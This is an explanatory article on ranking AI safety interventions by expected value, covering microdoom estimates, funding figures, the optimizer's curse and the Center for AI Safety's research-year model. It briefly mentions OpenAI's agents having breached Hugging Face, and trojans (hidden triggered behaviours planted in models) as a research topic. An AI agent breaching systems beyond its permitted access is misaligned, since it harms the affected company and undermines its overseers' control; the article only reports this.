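# Expected-value ranking of AI safety interventions and its critics

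## What an expected-value ranking is and who makes one

An expected-value ranking of AI safety interventions lists ways to spend money or labour on reducing risks from AI, ordered by how much good each does on average per dollar or year of work. An intervention can be a research grant, a training programme, a lobbying campaign, a video channel or anything else a donor could pay for. Some people publish their rankings as spreadsheets, but many more keep them in their heads and act on them.

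The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a grant certain to save 100. The method's central assumption is that these two grants are equally good, and much of the criticism starts with that assumption.

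A donor also needs to know what the next dollar adds (its marginal impact), compared with what would have happened without it (its counterfactual impact). A good track record does not establish either. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to what became MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, presents this as one of the funder's successes, noting that cohorts have grown from five fellows to around a hundred. That growth does not show what another $250,000 would add in 2026, when the programme turns away more than nine in ten applicants.

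The counterfactual half is just as hard to estimate. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, describes a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. The Coefficient officer involved thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them, so an evaluator can credit the grant with most of what they went on to build. If a second funder had been ready to support them, the grant would mainly have saved that funder money. 80,000 Hours argues that donors overestimate how often this happens, because philanthropy is not an efficient market and good projects go unnoticed. It also concedes that other funders sometimes had good reason not to fund a neglected project.

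### The general formula

Most attempts to put numbers on an intervention against catastrophe are versions of one calculation:

**good done per dollar = (P × F × V) ÷ C**

P is the probability of the catastrophe without the intervention, F is the fraction of that probability the intervention removes, V is the value of what survives as a result, and C is the cost. For the largest catastrophes, P is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. F should include only risk reduction that would not have happened anyway, so a grant that merely replaces another donor's money has an F of zero. F also has the least evidence behind it, because nobody can count the extinctions that past grants averted.

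In an example with invented numbers, a $1 million grant pays for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 10 per cent and the research removes 1/100,000 of that risk. The absolute reduction is one in a million, a unit some researchers call a microdoom. With 8 billion people alive, the grant saves 8,000 lives in expectation, at $125 each.

The other grant pays for screening against engineered pathogens. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone uses AI to make a pathogen that kills 10 million people, after which civilisation recovers. Suppose also that the screening removes 1 per cent of that chance. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.01 × 10 million, or 20,000 lives saved at $50 each, which puts screening well ahead of the first grant.

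So far the calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survives. Suppose there would be 800 billion of them, and let the value weight *w* be how much a future life counts relative to a present one. The research grant is now worth 8,000 + 800,000*w*. The screening grant stays at 20,000 if we assume, for simplicity, that the pandemic would not change how many people live later.

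| Weight on a future life (*w*) | Research grant | Screening grant | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 20,000 | Screening |
| 0.01 | 16,000 | 20,000 | Screening |
| 0.02 | 24,000 | 20,000 | Research |
| 1 | 808,000 | 20,000 | Research |

The order flips at *w* = 0.015. A donor who counts a future person at one hundredth of a living one should fund screening, while a donor who uses two hundredths should fund research, even if they agree on every fact about AI, pathogens and costs. When the weight is large enough, F, the weakest number in the calculation, has little effect on the ranking. At full weight the research grant is forty times better, so it would still rank first even if the estimate of F were thirty times too high.

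### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

The general formula suits a single grant. For comparing whole problems, such as AI risk against pandemics or poverty, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the same quantity into three factors:

- **Scale** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Tractability** (80,000 Hours says "solvability") = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
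- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply the three and the percentages cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar.

The research grant from the toy example, at *w* = 0, shows how the three factors match the formula. A 10 per cent chance of losing 8 billion lives makes scale 8 million expected lives per percentage point of the problem. Suppose the field spends $1 billion a year and that doubling this would solve 1 per cent of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 0.1 per cent increase, which would then solve 0.001 per cent of the problem and save 8,000 expected lives, the same result as before. Scale corresponds to P × V, and the other two factors together estimate F ÷ C.

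The match assumes that benefits grow in proportion to resources, so that the first thousandth of a doubling produces a thousandth of the doubling's benefit. In practice, returns usually diminish. If progress grows with the logarithm of resources, for example, the next million produces about 44 per cent more than the proportional estimate. A particular grant can also be far better or worse than the field's average opportunity, so a high score for AI risk does not show which of two AI grants is better.

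Multiplying quantities that span many orders of magnitude is awkward, so 80,000 Hours used to score each factor on a logarithmic scale and add the scores. This works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If one point stands for a factor of ten, an extra dollar does a hundred times as much good when spent on a problem whose total score is two points higher. The organisation published a list of such scores in 2017. In February of that year, it had also replaced its qualitative rating of solvability with the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve (*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 2017).

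The sums look more exact than they are. Suppose a doubling of resources is equally likely to solve 0.1 per cent of a problem or 10 per cent. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 per cent, but the expected value is 5.05 per cent, so averaging the scores understates tractability about fivefold. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* describes several errors that can come from using logarithmic scores, and another that can arise with or without them because the factors may be correlated. If AI is most dangerous in the scenarios where control is hardest to achieve, multiplying average scale by average tractability overstates the good a dollar does, and that error has no general upper limit. According to *Three factor framework for focus area selection*, 80,000 Hours itself urged caution in reading the totals.

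### Where the method came from

The very large V comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that the future could hold so many people that even a small reduction in the probability of extinction outweighs almost any benefit confined to the present.

The practice of dividing by cost came from charity evaluation. Two former hedge-fund analysts founded GiveWell in 2007 to find out which charities do the most with a donation. Its staff estimate figures such as what a programme spends to avert one death. They also record their value weights in the spreadsheet, including how much extra income for poor families counts as much as a child's life. GiveWell could use randomised trials of mosquito nets and cash transfers, but Bostrom had no trials to support his argument, and rankings of AI safety work lack them too.

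Effective altruism, a movement that took its name around 2011, brought the two approaches together. It asks people to give and work where they can do the most good. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both came out of the movement. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Many people in the movement came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. In the toy ranking, a longtermist would typically set *w* at or near 1. People who aren't longtermists can also have reason to care about AI risk, because even at *w* = 0 the research grant saves a life for $125 if the inputs are right.

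### Who ranks, and with how much money

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety. 80,000 Hours' best guess is that all philanthropic funding for the field had come to less than $5 billion by the middle of 2026. That guess relies heavily on Coefficient's giving, which had reached over $6 billion across all causes, with more than half going outside AI safety. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, so the $5 billion upper limit is uncertain. Coefficient is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours, as 80,000 Hours discloses in its guide.

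Coefficient gave over $400 million to AI safety in 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff expected to move about $1 billion in 2026 from Good Ventures alone, plus more from dozens of other funders they advise.

Very few people decide where this money goes. Hazell, who left Coefficient in early 2026, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He spent twenty minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. The grantmakers work at Coefficient and at other funders such as Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. Divided among 30 to 60 people, $1 billion a year is $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell saw plausible proposals fail or wait in a queue because nobody had time to read them properly. This is a reason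 to doubt that the funded proposals were simply the best available.

Few of these grantmakers compute the general formula; in AI safety they rely mostly on rules of thumb, intuition and conversations with colleagues. Coefficient requires a dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, but it applies this bar only to global health and wellbeing. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a ranking that is informal but strict. The grantmaker judges that unaligned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people and without their values, would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, and so funds only work that might delay or avert it. This one very high probability settles the ranking before the grantmaker compares any grants. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) proposes a public database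 of funding opportunities, tested with $1 million in small grants, which is closer to GiveWell's openness.

Shareholders in AI companies may give much larger sums. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes once OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects about $40 billion a year on the same condition.

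Half of that condition now holds, because Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. OpenAI had not yet listed, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) described it as the next large listing investors were watching. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) examines what the Anthropic listing means for charity. A company fund holds 5 per cent of the shares. Employees have pledged stock worth about $23 billion, which the company matches with up to three shares for each one pledged. The fund, pledges and matches were together worth about $144 billion at the closing price of 23 November. The seven founders have separately promised 80 per cent of their own equity, worth about $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes those promises as voluntary and revocable.

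Hardly any of this has been turned into cash yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. The company fund has not announced a timetable for paying anything out. The total also changes with the share price, which fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). By the same arithmetic, the $144 billion fell to about $121 billion and then rose to about $175 billion. No one has reserved it for AI safety, either. Charities for global health and animal welfare are courting the same donors, and the first recipients of a separate Anthropic commitment included a San Francisco food bank and a toy programme.

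Stan also worries that if grants for independent scrutiny of AI companies come to depend on those companies' share prices, the scrutiny will too. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents had breached the company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

### What a ranking can hide

Value weights are the easiest part of a ranking to miss. In the toy ranking, *w* has its own column, so a reader who disagrees with 0.02 can try 0.01 and see the order change. A grantmaker who ranks by judgement also gives future people some weight, perhaps without ever putting a number on it, so a rejected applicant has no stated weight to dispute.

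Leaving a group out of a ranking is harder to spot than giving it a low weight, because there is no entry to correct. The toy ranking counts only deaths and future lives, so it leaves out people disabled by the pathogen, workers who lose their jobs to AI, and animals. These groups effectively get a weight of zero, though nobody chose or argued for that weight.

An intervention can also do harm. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants they now regard as harmful, including advocacy that provoked a political backlash and weak research that discredited a promising approach. Such a grant has a negative F in the formula, but averaging hides this. The toy research grant removed one part in 100,000 of the risk. A grant with a 60 per cent chance of removing five parts in 100,000 and a 40 per cent chance of adding five has the same average effect. The two grants therefore rank equally,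 even though the second has a 40 per cent chance of making extinction more likely.

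## Estimates of how much existential risk a career or a grant removes

People usually estimate F, the fraction of a risk that an intervention removes, by guessing how much risk the whole field of AI safety could remove and then working out how much one more person would add to that reduction.

### The microdoom model

A model from 2023 does this for a career. It supposes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number would be 100,000, and that a field of that size would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points. Returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. With *n* people at work, the total reduction is

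**R(n) = 0.20 × ln(n) ÷ ln(100,000)**

One more person adds the difference between R(351) and R(350):

0.20 × ln(351/350) ÷ ln(100,000) = 0.20 × 0.002853 ÷ 11.513 = 0.0000496

That is 49.6 chances in a million, which the model's author gives as 49 microdooms.

On the same curve, R(350) is 10.2 percentage points, so in this model the 350 people already in the field account for half of the risk reduction that 100,000 could achieve. They average 291 microdooms each, about six times the 49 that the next person adds. Both numbers come from the same assumption, so anyone who doubts that a few hundred people had cut the risk of extinction by ten points before 2023 has the same reason to distrust the estimate of 49.

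The figure of 350 is also out of date. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) assumes a field of 300 to 10,000 people, but that range rests on a 2022 head count of 100 to 800. Funding is a better guide to the field's present size. At $150,000 per person per year, the top of Sempere's range, the $400 million that Coefficient gave in 2025 would pay for about 2,700 people, or 1,300 at $300,000 each to allow for computing and overheads. AI companies also employ their own safety staff. Assuming a field of 3,000 people, the model gives 5.8 microdooms per added career, less than an eighth of the original result.

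Two variants make different assumptions. One assumes that risk falls linearly by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 to 10,000 people, so each newcomer removes about 10 microdooms. The other assumes that the existing 350 people have together removed 10 percentage points of risk, and that a tenth of them account for nine-tenths of that reduction. The mean is then 286 microdooms per person, but the median is only 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile removes 269. A funder who pays for hundreds of careers can reasonably use the mean, but a student deciding whether to join the field will probably fall far below it.

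The author concluded that every version gives at least one microdoom per career. The inputs nearly guarantee this, because dividing twenty percentage points of risk reduction equally among 100,000 people gives two microdooms each, and people who join early get more than an equal share.

### From microdooms to lives and dollars

Saving the 8,000 expected lives in a microdoom would cost $40 million at $5,000 a life, roughly what the best global health charities needed when the model appeared. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* now gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024, which raises the figure to $44 million. *Can Bill Gates Save A Life for Under $2,000?* quotes a range of $3,500 to $5,500 across GiveWell's four top charities, so a microdoom would be worth $28 million to $44 million. These estimates exclude future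 generations, and governments spend much more than this per life to prevent deaths.

What does a microdoom actually cost? Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, put the cost of a safety researcher's whole career at $6 million on average. Combined with the logarithmic model, that gives:

| People in the field | Microdooms per added career | Cost per life saved |
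|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49.6 | $15 |
| 1,000 | 17.4 | $43 |
| 3,000 | 5.8 | $130 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | $430 |

Even in the last row, saving a life through AI safety costs less than a tenth as much as saving one with mosquito nets, so correcting the size of the field doesn't change the ranking. The ranking could change if we corrected the estimate that an ideal workforce would remove 20 points of risk. With 3,000 people in the field, AI safety and nets would save lives at the same cost if that workforce could remove only 0.47 points.

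Sempere guesses that the whole AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points. On the logarithmic curve, a field of 3,000 people that only just matched mosquito nets in cost-effectiveness would have removed about a third of a percentage point so far. That is well within his range, so a donor who shares his uncertainty can't be sure that AI safety beats nets when counting only people alive today.

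### Setting a bar for grants

The $44 million figure is relevant to a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria, but a donor who has already settled on existential risk needs to know how much the best available grant costs per microdoom removed. Sempere thinks that mistaking such figures for the price a donor should be willing to pay has inflated valuations of longtermist projects. In his example, a good pair of headphones is worth at least $6,000 to him, but he wouldn't pay that because he can buy excellent ones for under $500.

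His review, which SoGive commissioned some years before he posted it, proposes two outer limits. He states them per basis point of absolute risk, which is 0.01 percentage points, or 100 microdooms.

- **Fund enthusiastically** below about $5.4 million per basis point, or $54,000 per microdoom. At this price the $3 billion to $15 billion he thinks is available would buy the elimination of all existential risk, which he puts at 7 to 30 per cent.
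- **Reject** above about $3 billion per basis point, or $30 million per microdoom. This is what humanity would pay if it put 10 to 100 million people to work for 5 to 50 years and brought the risk from 100 per cent to zero.

The $44 million conversion is above his rejection line. An added career in a field of 3,000 costs about $1 million per microdoom, roughly nineteen times the bar for enthusiasm. Even the original estimate of 49 microdooms misses that bar by a factor of two. However, the bar rises with the money available. At the middle of his risk range, each further $10 billion devoted to existential risk raises it by about $5.4 million per basis point, so it could double if even a modest part of the Anthropic money went to this cause.

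Sempere uses the cost of ordinary technical safety research as a working benchmark between these limits, but the estimate depends heavily on the choice of average. His simulation gives a median cost of $27 million per basis point and a mean cost of $94 billion. The mean is so high because the research achieves almost nothing in some runs, which makes the cost per basis point extremely large. Averaging the risk removed per dollar instead gives 0.136 basis points per million dollars, or one basis point per $7.4 million. An expected-value ranking should use this last figure, since it averages the good done. It is close to the enthusiastic bar, but a reader who saw only the mean cost per basis point would reject the same research.

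Sempere considers ten methods for estimating what a grant achieves. Randomised trials are impossible because they would require comparing survival rates across many copies of the world, some with the grant and some without. Shapley values, which he calls "even more impossible", would divide credit among several funders who were all needed for a success. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the contributors could have joined, so computing it requires a separate counterfactual world for each combination of contributors. Natural experiments are possible but unlikely. A fellowship could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, but this would measure its effect on their careers rather than on the chance of a catastrophe.

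He recommends estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers or contacts with policymakers, and checking projects against the limits above. He gives a "maybe" to direct estimates of risk reduction and to surveys that ask people how much they value one project relative to another. He advises against scoring rubrics because a project with twice the points need not be twice as valuable. Comparing outputs also requires value weights, because someone has to decide how many papers are worth as much as one law.

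A donor could avoid this work by asking whether a grant would do more good than an established fund would with the same money. Sempere considered using the Long-Term Future Fund as this benchmark but decided against it. The fund spends about an hour on each grant, and the value of its next dollar falls as it receives more money. A more serious problem is that the comparison can be circular. If funder A holds back because B hasn't given, and B takes A's hesitation as a sign that A knows something, a good project can go unfunded even though neither has found a fault in it. Funders may also wait on purpose, hoping the other will pay for a project they both like so they can spend their own money elsewhere. In either case, the benchmark reflects what funders expect of one another and provides no independent evidence about the project.

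### AI safety against emergency food

Denkenberger and colleagues tried the direct estimate that Sempere rates a "maybe", and used it to compare AI safety with research on resilient foods. People could produce these foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, with little or no sunlight after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption. The simulation draws a value for each uncertain input from a range, computes the good done per dollar for both causes, and repeats this 32,000 times.

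The paper uses two sets of inputs for food. The survey model takes several of its inputs from a questionnaire sent to 32 researchers on global catastrophes. Eight replied, including two who co-wrote the paper and four affiliates of ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on resilient foods. The expert model uses the judgement of one co-author, Anders Sandberg. Both use the same model of AI safety, in which AI has roughly a 5 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and doubling all the safety work would avert 3 per cent of those catastrophes.

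The published abstract reports these levels of confidence that food research does more good per dollar than AI safety:

| Money spent on resilient foods | Survey model | Expert model |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar now | 98% | 99% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 84% | 93% |

The percentages are shares of simulation runs, so they reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not the chance that the model itself is wrong. The paper acknowledges this and considers uncertainty about the model to be the larger of the two.

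Much of the advantage of resilient foods comes from neglectedness. Spending on them had not reached $1 million, while the estimate for AI safety starts from $3 billion already spent. With logarithmic returns, the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so the next dollar for resilient foods does 400 times as much good as the next dollar for AI safety in the survey model and 100 times as much in the expert model. By the 100-millionth dollar, the advantage falls to about 6 times and 4 times, respectively.

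Those smaller ratios depend on a model of AI in which doubling safety work removes about 0.16 percentage points of existential risk, compared with 1.2 points in the microdoom model. Substituting the larger number makes AI safety about seven times as effective. That puts it ahead of the 100-millionth food dollar, but still far behind the next one. At the current margin, AI safety came out ahead only when three food inputs were set to their pessimistic ends in the survey model, and five in the expert model. The paper does not test the AI inputs this way, so its claim of robustness covers only the food side of the comparison.

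The two sets of food inputs also differ greatly. On average, the survey respondents thought that a sudden 10 per cent fall in world food production would destroy 13 per cent of humanity's long-term potential. Sandberg's figure was 0.03 per cent, more than 400 times lower. This input has the most influence on the survey model's estimate for food. Both models favour food, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the survey model reaches that result using a figure that is wildly wrong by Sandberg's estimate.

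The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, asked three specialists to review the paper. Alex Bates, a cost-effectiveness analyst, gave it 40 out of 100 and thought it premature to move money from AI safety to food on this evidence. He objected to the choice of AI safety as the comparator, because a mediocre case for food can look excellent beside a poor case for AI, and both could be worse than doing nothing. He also criticised the zero discount rate and called the cost of about $86 million to offset some 40 per cent of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war "prima facie absurd". Anca Hanea, an applied probabilist, gave the paper 80 but noted that nobody had tested whether a different model structure would change the result. Scott Janzwood, a political scientist who gave it 65, didn't consider himself qualified to judge the methods.

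The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and had since raised it, and they left discount rates to future work. They said that Sandberg had not seen the survey model's inputs when he chose his own. They also said that they had meant to attract money to food research, not to take it from AI safety. In response to the complaint about the comparator, they offered another, estimating that the first $100 million for resilient foods would be about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the last dollar spent by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient.

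### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

An estimated advantage of 10,000 to one is more often the result of a huge error than a sign that a donor has found an extraordinary opportunity, and a ranking tends to push such errors to the top.

Suppose a funder evaluates 20 grants that would each remove exactly one microdoom, and its estimates are unbiased with a standard error of one microdoom. The highest estimate will be about 2.9 microdooms on average, or about 3.5 with 100 grants, but the grant the funder picks will still remove only one. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the top-ranked option is biased upwards, and the bias grows with the number of options.

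Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, proposed a remedy for a closely related problem in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). Among his targets were people who argued that charities against human extinction must be best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He wanted donors to begin with a prior, a view of how much good such acts usually do, and to treat each new estimate as a noisy measurement that moves them only part of the way from it. Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. If the prior and the error both follow normal distributions,

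**adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)**

With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a grant's adjusted value is its estimated value divided by (1 + standard error²). A speculative grant with an estimated value of 10 and a standard error of 10 has an adjusted value of 10 ÷ 101, or about 0.1. A well-studied grant with an estimated value of 1 and a standard error of 0.5 has an adjusted value of 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The adjustment therefore reverses their ranking, since the speculative grant's value falls from ten times the well-studied grant's to about an eighth of it.

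If the error is as large as the estimate *X*, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which falls as *X* grows beyond 1. An estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Multiplying every estimate by a fixed fraction, such as 1 per cent, is not a substitute for this adjustment, because a donor who does so will still prefer the bigger claim.

The adjustment doesn't change every ranking. If two estimates share a prior and are equally unreliable, both shrink in the same proportion and stay in the same order. Most comparisons between AI safety grants are probably close to this case. The survey model's comparison of food with AI is too, because the two estimates have similarly wide ranges, though the gap between them would narrow. Shrinkage matters most in comparisons between a speculative estimate and a solid one, such as an AI safety career at $130 a life and mosquito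 nets at $5,500.

### Who chooses the prior

Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) recalls that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who also recommended Bayesian adjustment, called it "straightforward". The arithmetic is. But the standard deviation of 1 in the example came from nowhere, and the result depends on it:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Speculative grant (10, error 10) | Well-studied grant (1, error 0.5) |
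|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.00 |

The order flips at about 3.3. A donor should choose the well-studied grant if they think good opportunities vary a little, and the speculative one if they think opportunities vary a lot. For donors with the same evidence, the ranking depends on their prior, much as it depended on *w* in the toy example.

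Karnofsky's own illustration has the same weakness. The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers by adding 10 imaginary average reviews to each beer's real ones, so that three enthusiasts can't put an obscure beer at the top. He believed the site had once added more than 10, and that when it changed the number, little-known beers overtook the famous ones. He could find no formal justification for adding 10 rather than 1 or 100. In a comment on the post, David Barry showed that adjusted estimates for charities also depend heavily on the starting assumption. Starting from a published estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease, he got an adjusted cost of $4,500 if charities' cost-effectiveness varies over four orders of magnitude, and $260 if it varies over one.

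The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a true value as high as 10 is less than one in 10²³, so a donor who adopts this prior has practically ruled out very large effects before looking at any evidence. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, replied to Karnofsky that he accepted the principle of adjusting but that in some cases, including extravagant claims, the right distribution is neither normal nor log-normal. Large estimates shrink less under a prior that gives extreme values more probability.

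The prior can describe either the good done per dollar or only the fraction F. A prior on good done per dollar shrinks the whole product in a microdoom calculation, because the 8 billion people are part of what makes the claim look extravagant. A prior on F shrinks only F, and the donor still multiplies the result by 8 billion. The second approach makes AI safety look much stronger. It also seems better suited to existential risk, because the size of the population is known and F is a guess.

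Karnofsky thinks it is also a mistake to choose a very wide prior and take rough estimates more or less at face value, because people do know something about how much their acts usually achieve. The more GiveWell's staff investigated a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism they found. This supports scepticism, although it comes from health charities, where the staff had evidence to examine.

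In a follow-up post for GiveWell, Karnofsky argued that it can be rational to require only that an option clear a minimum bar for estimated cost-effectiveness, and then to choose by how robust the evidence is. Donors who follow this advice will pass over some speculative grants that would have been worth making. Someone must also decide how robust the evidence needs to be, and *On priors* traces much of the disagreement among effective altruists about causes to that judgement. Karnofsky did not think he could usefully write down his own prior. He preferred to say openly when he was relying on intuition and let other people argue with it, because he thought a formula built only from what he could name and justify would often be less accurate than his intuition.

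## The Center for AI Safety's ranking of programmes for researchers

A funder who cannot estimate F well can count something that comes before it, such as the useful research a grant produces. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and tries to draw more people into the field, commissioned models that take this approach. They compare seven programmes that train researchers or try to interest them in safety. The unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), a proxy for risk reduction, as viewer-minutes are in a 2025 ranking of AI safety video channels.

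The modellers considered using units of existential risk, which would have let them compare very different programmes. They decided against it because they would have had to assume how much risk a year of research removes. Organisers can find out more easily, and sooner, how many people attend a workshop and what they work on afterwards.

### How the model counts research

One QARY is a year of work (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community. The scientist is at peak productivity, does the work now, and studies something as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them). Work that differs in these respects counts for more or less than one QARY.

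For each participant, the model adds up 60 years:

**QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt**

S is a value weight for the person's job and A is their research ability. The other terms change over time: h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, d is the discount for later work, and k is the probability that the person is still in AI. The modellers calculate this total with and without the programme. The programme's benefit is the difference, summed over all participants.

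In the Center for AI Safety's simplest published example, 100 average scientists work on topics irrelevant to safety. A $100,000 programme raises the relevance of all their later work from 0 to 0.01. Over 60 years, each scientist contributes 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). The group's total is 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million spent. The example ignores discounting, retirement and people who leave the field.

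### The ranking

Four of the seven programmes are for students. The Atlas Fellowship gave high-school students scholarships and a ten-day course. MLSS was the Center's own summer course for undergraduates, which it has since discontinued. The student group is a composite of several expensive groups at top universities, and the stipends pay undergraduates to do safety research. The other three are for professionals at machine-learning conferences: a social and a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest such conferences, and a prize for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later.

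The modellers add their adjustments one stage at a time. All the results below are in QARYs per $1 million:

| Programme | Cost | Participants only | Plus job weights | Plus ability and relevance | Plus productivity, leaving AI and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 15 | 39 | 340 | **4.7** |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | **19** |
| Student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | **140** |
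| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | **340** |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 1,800 | 690 | 5,500 | **390** |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 3,100 | 6,500 | 47,000 | **3,300** |
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 34,000 | 77,000 | 394,000 | **29,000** |

The social is rated about 6,000 times as cost-effective as Atlas. Much of its lead over the other professional programmes comes from its low cost of about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize. But giving $1 million to socials would not produce 29,000 QARYs, because it would pay for 192 of them and the modellers say that socials scale badly. They say a funder with a large budget should probably support several kinds of programme.

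The figures are also averages, and the marginal return can be much lower. The modellers include a hypothetical version of the workshop with $75,000 less in awards. It costs $35,000 and yields 250 QARYs, while the real one yields 360. The extra $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the real workshop's average.

Atlas does badly mainly because it costs so much per participant. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, the write-up of the student results, cautions that Atlas had broader aims than technical safety research and that the model leaves them out. The modellers also chose the inputs for Atlas without its organisers, who were too busy to help, and say they leaned towards optimism to compensate. The Center's own summer course ranks second from last, which is some evidence against favouritism, although most of the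 programmes other than Atlas have links to the Center.

### What the weights decide

A professor's year counts as 10 scientist-years, and a year from an engineer or a PhD student counts as 0.1. If one professor and nine PhD students attend an event, the professor supplies 92 per cent of the weighted labour. That share falls to about 62 per cent once the students graduate, because in the model a graduate is worth 0.67 of a scientist on average. Weighting by job more than doubles the social's score, because the social attracts many professors. It cuts the trojan prize's score by more than half, because so many of the entrants are engineers.

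Relevance varies even more. The Center counts trojan research as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and power aversion (the study of how to keep AI systems from seeking power) as 100 times as relevant. It gives some other machine-learning research a relevance weight of 0.1 or zero.

With weights this far apart, small changes in what people study can produce large benefits. The model assumes that half of the research by the prize's scientists, professors and PhD students already concerns trojans and that the rest has a relevance of 0.1, so the average is 5.05. The prize then moves 2 per cent of their later research to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. Most of the prize's benefit comes from this small increase, which lasts for years.

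The modellers also score a hypothetical prize, similar to the trojan prize but for work on power aversion. If the entrants start from the same average relevance, moving 2 per cent of their research to a topic with a relevance of 100 raises that average by 1.9, compared with 0.1 for the trojan prize. The hypothetical prize yields 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the original, even though it pays out $15,000 less in awards. It scores 9,900 QARYs per $1 million, against 390, which puts it ahead of the real workshop. The lower cost explains a factor of 1.3, and the topic explains nearly all the rest. The gain would be smaller if power aversion were only 10 times as relevant as robustness.

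The modellers say that two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. This matters a great deal for the ranking when programmes promote different topics, as the two prizes do, but less if the change affects every programme equally.

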